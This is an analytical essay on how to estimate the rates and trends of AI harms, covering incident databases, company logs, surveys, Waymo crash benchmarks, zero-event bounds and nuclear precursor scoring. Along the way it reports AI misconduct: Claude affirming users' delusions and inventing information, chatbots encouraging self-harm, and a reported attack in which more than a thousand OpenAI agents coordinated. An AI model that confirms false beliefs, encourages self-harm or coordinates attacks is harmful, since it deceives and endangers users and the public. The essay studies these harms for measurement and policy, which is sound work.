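The grades reflect how certain it is that AI was used, not whether it did damage. The impersonation of the chief executive of LastPass, a password company, with a cloned voice counts as confirmed, although the site lists it only as an attempt. A fake kidnapping in 2023 with an apparently cloned voice is only suspected. That grade is sensible because someone who hears a voice on the phone can rarely prove afterwards that it was synthetic.

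A confirmed case may not have independent support. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases have fewer than two. The publisher is often the AI company, which has the best evidence but also decides which cases to reveal. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no company logs, so that attack is more likely to be rated strong or suspected.

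The site lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. According to the site, these are counts of published reports, so they reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Because the attacks are graded, an analyst can check the rise by counting only the confirmed ones. If only the weaker grades were growing, the rise might come from security firms becoming quicker to suspect AI.

The site also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. In all 27 attacks from 2024, AI only assisted a human. In 79 of the 177 attacks from 2026, it did some of the work itself, either semi-autonomously or alone. Growing press interest could more easily explain a rise in the total than a rise in this share, though reporters may find autonomous attacks more exciting.

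### What company logs show, and what they don't

Companies can study all their users, including those who never complain. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the 0.15% figure on suicidal planning, also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

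None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, and some users will inevitably discuss theirs with a chatbot. If ChatGPT were good at helping suicidal people, more of them might start using it, which would raise the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning.

Finding out whether ChatGPT helps or harms these users would require a comparison. OpenAI could, for example, release a safety update to a random half of its users a month early and compare how often people in each half showed signs of suicidal planning. This would still measure only what people type, and OpenAI could not tell from its logs whether a user had died or had stopped using the product.

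At least one press report, *ChatGPT* on the German technology news site heise, applied the 0.15% to conversations instead of users and arrived at 1.2 million conversations. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and mentions suicide in one, that person counts fully towards the share of users, but only one of their 20 conversations counts towards the share of conversations.

### Why small errors matter when cases are rare

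OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

Two numbers describe the accuracy of such a detector. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it catches, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users (0.15%) really do show signs of suicidal planning, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 90%:

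| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 999 | 9,985 |
| Total flagged | 2,349 | 11,335 |
| **Share of users flagged** | **0.23%** | **1.13%** |
| Flagged users who are real cases | 57% | 12% |

The first detector gives a figure about one and a half times the true share, and the second more than seven times, though both sound accurate. False alarms also make changes harder to detect. If the true share halved to 0.075%, the share flagged would fall by only 29% with the first detector and 6% with the second, so a safety team that had halved the problem might conclude that its work had hardly helped.

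An analyst who knows how accurate the detector is can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first detector this gives (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.15%. But the correction is only as accurate as the figures that go into it. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 99.9% when it is really 99.85%, the corrected result is about 0.21%, more than a third too high.

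OpenAI doesn't give its detector's sensitivity or specificity in its post, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for detection errors, so outsiders can't judge how far off that figure might be.

It is usually more practical to have experts read a random sample of the flagged conversations and estimate what share are real cases. Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, the detector misses 150 people, or about one in every 6,650 users it doesn't flag, so experts who read unflagged users' conversations at random would almost never find one. A company can use a second, much looser detector to choose which of these conversations the experts should read. The experts will also disagree about some conversations. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

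### Harm that users enjoy

Logs can also reveal harm that the user doesn't recognise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*. They wanted to know how often a conversation leads people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. They call all of these "disempowerment".

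A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could plausibly have such an effect. To protect privacy, they had language models rate the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and summarise groups of similar ones. In conversations rated severe for false beliefs, Claude would confirm a delusion or invent information. In some conversations, it told users who thought they were being stalked that ordinary events were proof of a conspiracy.

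Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The models also flagged signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it because it didn't sound like them.

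The researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice went badly. That is likely, but grading mistakes could inflate the figures. In tests, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. The 0.076% rated "severe" amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly raised one in 2,000 of the others to "severe", about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes.

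Sharma and colleagues also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that people use the other chatbot as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher rate, even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

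The study found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Most of the people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it and expressed no regret. A complaint form would miss these people, and a company that judged its chatbot by user ratings would count their conversations as successes.

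Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any particular model, partly because the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can find victims who never appear in a company's logs. If a student makes a fake nude of a classmate with software on his own laptop, no company has a record of it, and the classmate has never used the software. Surveys can also find people who lost money to a voice-cloning scam and told neither the police nor their bank.

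The most important part of a survey's design is how people get into the sample. Researchers who advertise for victims of deepfakes will find many, but they can't use those responses to estimate how common victims are. To do that, they need to sample at random from a nearly complete list of the population, such as postal addresses, and work hard to get answers from people with no particular interest in the subject.

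Suppose researchers ask 10,000 randomly chosen adults whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of them in the past year, and 200 say yes. The estimate is 2%, with a margin of sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the next year's survey finds 2.3%, chance could easily explain the difference, so even large surveys are slow to detect a trend.

Because victims are rare, a small error rate can greatly inflate the count here too. If 1% of people who have never been victims tick the wrong box or misunderstand the question, they account for about half of the 200. Follow-up questions about what happened and when help. The date matters because people often remember an upsetting event as more recent than it was.

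Victims may not know whether AI was involved, so it is better to ask them first what happened and what harm it did, then whether they think AI played a part, and finally how they know. An analyst could then grade the answers much as *AI Hacking Incidents* grades attacks. Deepfakes pose a further problem because some victims have never seen the image.

Surveys can also measure the reporting rate directly by asking victims whom they told. If 40 of the 200 went to the police and two spoke to a journalist, the police would know of about 20% of cases and the press would know of about 1%. The 1% would be very rough because it is based on only two people, but it would still give an idea of how much a news-sourced database was missing.

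Surveys can't measure suicides because people who have died can't respond, so counting suicides requires coroners' records. Children are among the likely victims of fake nudes, but interviewing them usually requires a parent's permission, which may exclude children who haven't told their parents.

### What a transparency report should contain

Regular transparency reports, which Narayanan and Kapoor called for in 2023, could put much of this information in one place. Here is what one entry might look like, with invented numbers:

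| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful event | The chatbot recommends a dose of medicine that could cause serious injury |
| Unit and period | Conversations, October to December |
| Exposure | 3 billion conversations, 200 million of them about health |
| Flagged by the detector | 600,000 conversations |
| Check of flagged cases | Doctors read 2,000 chosen at random and confirmed 30% |
| Estimate of missed cases | 20 to 40 per million conversations |
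| Estimated rate | About 75 to 105 per million conversations |
| Known injuries | 14 complaints that mention an injury, 3 confirmed so far |
| Change of method | New detector from 1 November, which finds 15% more cases than the old one |

The row on known injuries separates bad advice from harm to people. Only three injuries are confirmed, but the other bad answers may have led to injuries too, because most users would never tell the company what happened next. The company could learn more by contacting a random sample of the affected users, with their consent, and asking whether they took the dose. It should also count complaints from people who don't use the product, such as somebody whose face appears in a fake image.

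The last row matters because companies keep improving their detectors, and a better detector will make a chatbot look more dangerous even if the chatbot hasn't changed. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with its past ones. A company can largely solve this by running the old and new detectors side by side for a month and publishing both results.

Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. Independent clinicians could grade a random sample of conversations, with names removed, without seeing the company's own grades. Companies could also use the same definitions. Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions they gave to their language models, so OpenAI or Google could classify their own chatbots' conversations the same way and report the results for health, relationships and software separately.

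## Turning incident counts into rates and trends

Hardly any company publishes a rate of harm, so anyone who wants to know whether a harm is growing has to build a rate from whatever is public. Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for this. After fixing the question with their SORT template, the analyst estimates two quantities for each of two periods: the total harm, and the exposure that gave rise to it. The change in danger per use is then

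change in harm per exposure = (harm₂ / harm₁) / (exposure₂ / exposure₁)

Their simplest example is self-driving cars. Companies reported 537 crashes with injury or property damage to the US road safety agency NHTSA in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. The cars' annual mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million, so although reported crashes nearly doubled, crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5.

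### Grading the evidence

The crash figures come straight from official reports, but the mileage doesn't. Mengesha and colleagues pieced it together from an industry association's estimates and Waymo's announcements, so it deserves less trust. They sort estimates into four tiers:

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source that counts the thing directly | Crash reports to NHTSA |
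| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Miles driven by all self-driving cars |
| 3 | Experts who give a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a face recognition match, where only a few cases a year are documented |
| 4 | None: the analyst abstains | Any quantity whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or on which experts can't agree |

The car crash rate is only as reliable as its mileage estimate, which depends on Waymo's share of the industry. That share is 49% according to one source and 68% according to another, and the researchers used the average. Using only one source would make the 2025 rate about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, depending on the source. Both are below 9.4, so the direction of the trend is the same either way.

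Trends are often easier to establish than totals, because an undercount by the same proportion in both periods cancels out. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about one type of cryptocurrency scam in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Surveys that ended in 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body, so the true numbers could be 20 times higher, but the increase would still be about 50%. This holds only if the same share of victims complained in both years, and the surveys are too old to show whether they did.

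### Five labels for a trend

The two trends together give one of four labels:

| | Harm per exposure is falling | Harm per exposure is rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure is rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure is falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The fifth label, "unclassifiable", is for cases where the analyst can't establish one of the trends. Mengesha and colleagues treat it as a proper finding because a government can learn from it which data are missing.

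The labels describe the direction of change but not the size of the harm. A "mitigating" harm can be huge, and it can still grow if use grows faster than each use gets safer. A "concentrating" harm that kills thousands of people may need attention sooner than an "escalating" one that has hurt a dozen.

The method also mishandles steady exposure. In the description of the grid, steady exposure with rising harm per exposure counts as "escalating". But the formal version, which produces the published results, labels a case unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of flat. If a chatbot kept having a million conversations a year while its medical advice became twice as dangerous, the formal version would label the case unclassifiable despite the clear warning in the data. Anyone who uses the method should therefore look at the harm-per-exposure trend by itself before reading the label.

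### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

The main worked example concerns the number of conversations, in each of 2024 and 2025, in which a US user sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues first looked for recorded cases. A language model found two entries in the AI Incident Database that fitted the question for 2024, and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 from 2025 were more mixed:

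- six cases of individual suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts
- three reports of safety tests, in which researchers had provoked bad answers
- three composite reports, which describe a pattern and not an event

The model estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm in the 2025 entries. Nearly all of them come from two of the composite reports. One concerns chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The other concerns OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, a count of people at risk rather than of bad replies. The researchers treat recorded incidents as a minimum for the true harm, but this estimate can't be used that way.

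In the OECD's monitor, the number of matching entries rose almost tenfold, from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite reports, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to support a claim of a tenfold rise.

No source counts these conversations directly, so the main estimate is Tier 2. It goes like this:

1. Start with ChatGPT's weekly users, take the 18% or so who are in the US, and scale up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gives about 34 million US users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
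2. Assume that 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users.
3. Add up the weeks. This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. Multiply by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests of its default model: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
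| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose by two thirds while the danger of each conversation fell by 44%, so the label is "mitigating". (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but states roughly the right answer.)

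### Where the 58.6% comes from

All four estimates are rough, so the researchers also calculate how much weight each label deserves. The analyst gives every estimate an uncertainty factor, *u*. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% chance that the truth lies between 2 million and 8 million. A computer then draws many random values for each quantity:

X = estimate × e^(σZ), with σ = ln(u) / 1.96

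Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Each set of four draws gives one possible pair of trends, and the computer records the label for that pair.

For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a factor of 2 for both harm estimates and 1.5 for both exposure estimates. With the rounded figures above, their formulas give a fall in harm per exposure in about 82% of draws and a rise in about 14%, with the rest too close to flat to count as either. To be cautious, the method then subtracts the 14% from the 82%, splits the remaining 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the same proportions, and assigns everything else to "unclassifiable". The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

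In about 82% of the model's draws, chatbots became safer per conversation. The 58.6% figure is lower because of the adjustment, so it is not the probability that they became safer. Both numbers depend on uncertainty factors that the researchers describe as rough. If the harm estimates could be off by a factor of 3 instead of 2, "mitigating" would get about 39% and "unclassifiable" about 49%.

### An improvement built into the inputs

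A bigger problem appears when the estimate is written out:

harm = users × 0.15% × share of bad replies

exposure = users × 0.15%

Dividing one by the other cancels the user numbers, the market shares and the 0.15%, leaving only the share of bad replies, though busier months count for more in the yearly average. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is OpenAI's test result, averaged over the year. OpenAI's new models did better in OpenAI's own tests, and the method applies that result to every chatbot in the country.

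The random draws don't account for this because they treat errors in harm and exposure as unrelated. If the number of users is wrong, harm and exposure are both wrong by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. A more serious error could arise because the test grades may not apply to real conversations or to other companies' products. The uncertainty factors are at best a guess at the size of that error.

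These figures may not apply, for several reasons. OpenAI's tests each used one company's models, in conversations chosen because they were hard. Models also tend to get worse over very long conversations, and several of the people who died had used them that way. OpenAI had no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption. ChatGPT's share of use had shrunk to about 60% by the end of 2025, and Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots tend to agree with their users, had 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025 and was popular with teenagers. Most of the well-known deaths involved teenagers.

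If no other chatbot had improved, the share of bad replies in 2025 would be roughly 44% instead of 33%. That is still lower than 60%, so it is fairly safe to say the share fell, provided ChatGPT's improvement was real. But most of the improvement would have happened in one company's product.

The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in a year is a count of conversations, not victims. The absolute numbers are probably too high, because a model that fails 60% of deliberately difficult conversations presumably fails a smaller share of ordinary ones. But the 0.15% figure leaves out people who mention self-harm without explicit signs of planning or intent, which lowers the estimate.

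Yearly totals also hide what happened inside 2025. Here are three points from the same inputs, with the July figure interpolated along a straight line:

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot users per week | 34 million | about 160 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week | 51,000 | 240,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 60% | 8% |
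| **Harmful conversations per week** | **31,000** | **144,000** | **29,000** |

On these inputs, harm rose almost fivefold and then fell back to its starting level, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. The claim that total harm is increasing is therefore true of the two years but not of the last months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period, though a quarterly comparison would have shown this one.

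### Why deliberate attacks resist this method

Car crashes and bad replies happen during ordinary use, and somebody usually records how much use there is, which gives us a denominator for a rate. Attackers don't report how many people they have targeted, and failed attacks often leave no trace, so we have no total number of attempts to divide by.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial companies, using data from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop is probably noise, because the organisations that send data to Verizon change from year to year. Almost every recorded incident at a large company was a successful breach (96% in the second year). That success rate seems implausibly high, and companies probably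 deal with failed attacks themselves without outsiders hearing about them. The researchers declined to give an estimate.

For deepfake investment scams the answer depends on the choice of denominator. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 between 2024 and 2025, an increase of half. Two denominators are possible:

| Exposure means | Change in exposure | Harm per exposure |
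|---|---|---|
| US adults who use the internet, about 249 million | None | Up by half |
| Attempted scams, if they tripled (an invented figure) | × 3 | Down by half |

Nobody knows how many attempts there were. Security companies publish figures such as a 1,300% increase in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres, but these cover only attempts detected by their customers' systems. The researchers suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they don't trust the data enough to classify the trend.

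They also consider the number of internet users a weak denominator, because most of those people never meet a scammer. For a government, though, it may be a better denominator than the number of attempts. Police forces publish murders per 100,000 residents, not per attempted murder. If fraudsters send ten times as many fake videos and each is half as likely to work, five times as many people lose their savings, even though the success rate has fallen. Harm per attempt is useful for narrower purposes, such as judging whether people are learning to recognise fakes.

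### Phases borrowed from epidemics

Another approach is to name a phase instead of estimating a rate. These are the six phases of Abraham and colleagues, whose automatic version barely agreed with California's official collision reports:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't prove that none happened |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
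| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Few and minor incidents, with working safeguards |

A government could match its response to the phase, from monitoring at first to compulsory reporting and audits later. But applying these definitions requires a rate, and the researchers often had only counts. Their rules put self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025. They explain that the cause was more driving, but their own definition of rapid expansion excludes such growth. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of crashes per mile fell over roughly the same period.

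Deepfakes are a harder case, because no authority records them and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, from March 2017 to September 2025, and built a model in four steps:

1. Count the incidents in each month, and scale up the last four months to allow for late reports.
2. Estimate exposure from the "stars" on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark. Each one loses half its weight every 24 months, to allow for tools going out of date.
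3. Predict each month's incidents from this exposure, from Google searches for "deepfake" and from a smooth curve over time.
4. Compare the actual number with the prediction, and have an algorithm find the dates when the gap shifts.

The algorithm found the important shift in March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The researchers call this "endemic and unmitigated" and stress that the shift came about a year before the raw counts began to rise sharply.

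GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they reflect how many programmers found a project interesting, not how many people used it or how often. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude with a phone app, for example, has probably never visited GitHub. Step 3 also already includes a curve over time, so the remainder measures departures from that curve rather than how dangerous the tools are.

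The estimated date of the break also depends on how the model is set up. When the researchers varied how fast the stars lose weight, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. In a more detailed version of the model, the main jump comes in January 2023. The database recorded only about ten deepfake incidents between October 2021 and December 2022, so a few news stories could easily move the break by months. The main text connects March 2022 with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but an appendix describes Roop as the tool behind a viral explosion in 2023.

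The labels also differ between versions. In the full set of six phases, the same 43 months are "endemic and mitigated". In the more detailed version, February to September 2025 is "rare and mitigated", although the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month then, more than ever before. The number of stars had grown so much that the incidents looked few by comparison.

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether policies had worked by comparing the three months before each one with the three months after. They found that a change to TikTok's rules in August 2020 was a clear success and that the EU's AI Act had no detectable effect. They conclude that platforms can suppress deepfakes where broad laws can't. This may be right, since a platform can delete a video, but a law can't recall software that thousands of people have copied. However, the database was recording only about one deepfake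 incident every four months in 2020, so the TikTok result rests on perhaps one or two incidents on either side of the change. That is too few to support the conclusion, even with a p-value of 0.002.

The database recorded two or three deepfake incidents a year before March 2022 and about 78 a year afterwards. Changes in press attention could account for a good part of this increase, but no plausible change would account for all of it. The series doesn't show whether each tool or each user became more dangerous. The forecasts reflect this uncertainty, with three standard methods predicting 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

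### Compared with what?

Even a perfect rate of harm leaves something out, because AI often replaces a person who also makes mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis needs the net harm:

net harm = exposure × (AI's harm rate − harm rate of what it replaces)

Robotaxis are the one use of AI for which good public figures exist for every part of this calculation. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares their crash rates with the rates of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured somebody, set off an airbag or were suspected of causing serious injury. The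 largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer causing injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer setting off an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The intervals below allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human figures as exact:

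| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| One vehicle hits another from behind, with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

These figures count every crash regardless of fault, including those that even a perfect driver could not avoid, such as being hit from behind. The result has also been stable. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier study of only 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes.

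Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, so it matters whether others find the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, on a small sample. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The 35% and 90% figures cover different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain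 the lower one.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many people drive old ones without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that addressed this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest models.

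The human crash rate also needs adjusting. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks aren't adjusted for time of day, because Waymo says there are no suitable data on when people drive. They also don't show how Waymo compares with taxi drivers, or with people who are sober and paying attention.

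None of these problems looks big enough to reverse the result. Over 271.3 million miles, the formula gives 271.3 × (0.67 − 3.77), or about 841 fewer injury crashes. This assumes that every mile replaced one that a person would have driven. But some passengers would have taken a bus, which is safer than a car, and some miles are empty trips to the next passenger. There would still be fewer injury crashes overall as long as at least 18% of the miles replaced human driving (183 / 1,024).

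Crash figures leave out other harms. They would not count a patient whose ambulance arrived late because a robotaxi was in its way, for example. Streetsblog lists robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles, passed school buses or parked in bike lanes, and reports that robotaxis spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

### Why few other uses allow this comparison

The Waymo comparison depends on a legal duty to report crashes, a company willing to publish its mileage, and decades of records on how often humans crash. Some other self-driving companies don't meet these conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it can only compare the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and doesn't measure how often the cars crash. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system needs improvement.

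For most other uses, the human rate is missing. Note-taking software for doctors would be a feasible next case. An auditor could compare recordings of 1,000 consultations with the notes that doctors and the software wrote, and count the errors that could hurt a patient. As long as the auditor didn't know who had written which notes, this would give a human rate and a software rate for the same job.

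Chatbots are much harder to assess, because it often isn't clear what they replace. A man who tells a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts might otherwise have called a crisis line, told a friend or told nobody. A chatbot that responds badly 8% of the time may well be worse than the crisis line, but it could be a great deal better than telling nobody. It is hard to compare the chatbot with a friend, because there are no records of how often friends say the wrong thing.

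## What past incidents say about disasters that have not happened

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate for them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimating the probability of one is meaningless, while many risk advocates treat the break-ins of 2026 as evidence about it. To judge between them, we need to know what we can infer about a very large accident from a record of small ones, or of none.

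### What a clean record can show

Surgeons often report a series of operations in which nobody died. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues reminded them that this doesn't make the risk zero, and recommended a rule by the statistician James Hanley. If a disaster has not occurred in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/*n*.

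To see why, suppose each operation carries a risk *r*. The chance that *n* operations all go well is (1 − r)^n. The upper bound is the risk at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. The series contained no reports of patients losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

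Suppose an AI agent has reconfigured a power grid 30,000 times without causing a blackout. The upper bound on its blackout rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000 changes. If it makes 100,000 changes next year, its record is compatible with as many as ten expected blackouts. The bound on next year's expected number of disasters is three times next year's use divided by all use so far, so it is very weak for a technology whose use is growing quickly.

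We could instead treat each year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as one trial. Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 53% a year. We use the exact formula here because 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few trials. This bound is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record, and a government that used it as its best guess would badly overreact. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when later decisions rely on them.

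The alternative is to start from a prior, a statement of what one believed before seeing the data. But with so little data, the prior largely determines the answer. Three standard priors meant to express ignorance give chances of 17%, 10% and 0% for a catastrophe next year. The same paper therefore recommends putting whatever one knows into the prior and being open about it.

Years without a disaster are still evidence, though weak, that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks a risk of 10% a year and a risk of 0.1% a year are equally likely. After four years without a disaster, they should give the higher figure a 40% chance instead of 50%. If they think the danger begins only with models more capable than today's, those years should hardly change their estimate.

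### When the rule fails

The calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk. Even under that assumption, Challenger's nine successful flights gave little reassurance, because they were compatible with a risk of up to 28% per flight. The tenth launch took place in unusually cold weather, which stiffened the seals, so the earlier flights were poor evidence about it. AI companies replace their models every few months and give them more access each time, so most of the record concerns systems that people no longer use.

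The trials must also be independent. If a model has a flaw that appears only on a particular date, every copy would fail on the same day, so a million conversations with it are not a million separate tests for that flaw. Agents can also affect one another. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents coordinated in the July attack that reached Hugging Face. Counting them as a thousand independent trials would be a serious mistake.

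Finally, some disasters are too severe to allow the number of trials needed to estimate their risk. Showing that the annual risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without one. A death in a long series of operations is a tragedy, but surgeons can use it to improve their estimate of the risk, whereas a disaster that killed most people would leave few people to use a better estimate.

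### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, since they can't wait for meltdowns to find out how likely they are. They study precursors, which are events that take a plant part of the way to an accident. A review committee recommended this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1978, and the commission set up a programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the following year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method, which in outline goes like this:

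1. Plant operators have to report certain events. A contractor screens the reports and discards about 85% of them.
2. For the rest, an analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant. The model contains the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core, with a probability for each failure.
3. The analyst marks whatever really failed as failed, leaves the other parts at their usual probabilities, and recalculates the chance of core damage.

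In a simplified example with invented numbers, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is disassembled for maintenance. Both events happened, so each has a probability of 1. The other generator started, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it had failed, a steam-driven pump would have failed 1 time in 50, and the crew would have been too slow to restore power 1 time in 5. The probability of all three failures is 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/5, or 1 in 25,000.

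An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2024 the commission received 165 reports and identified ten precursors, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). One was a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant, which scored 4 in a million. Two of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024 made up about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would have given each of them the same weight as any other precursor.

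One limit of the scores is that a low-scoring event can resemble a later accident more closely than a high-scoring one, as happened before Three Mile Island. In March 1978, faulty instruments at Rancho Seco in California led operators to let the steam generators boil dry, an event analysts later scored at 3 in 10. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which the analysts scored at only 1 in 1,000. A stuck relief valve of the same kind then played a central part in the Three Mile Island accident.

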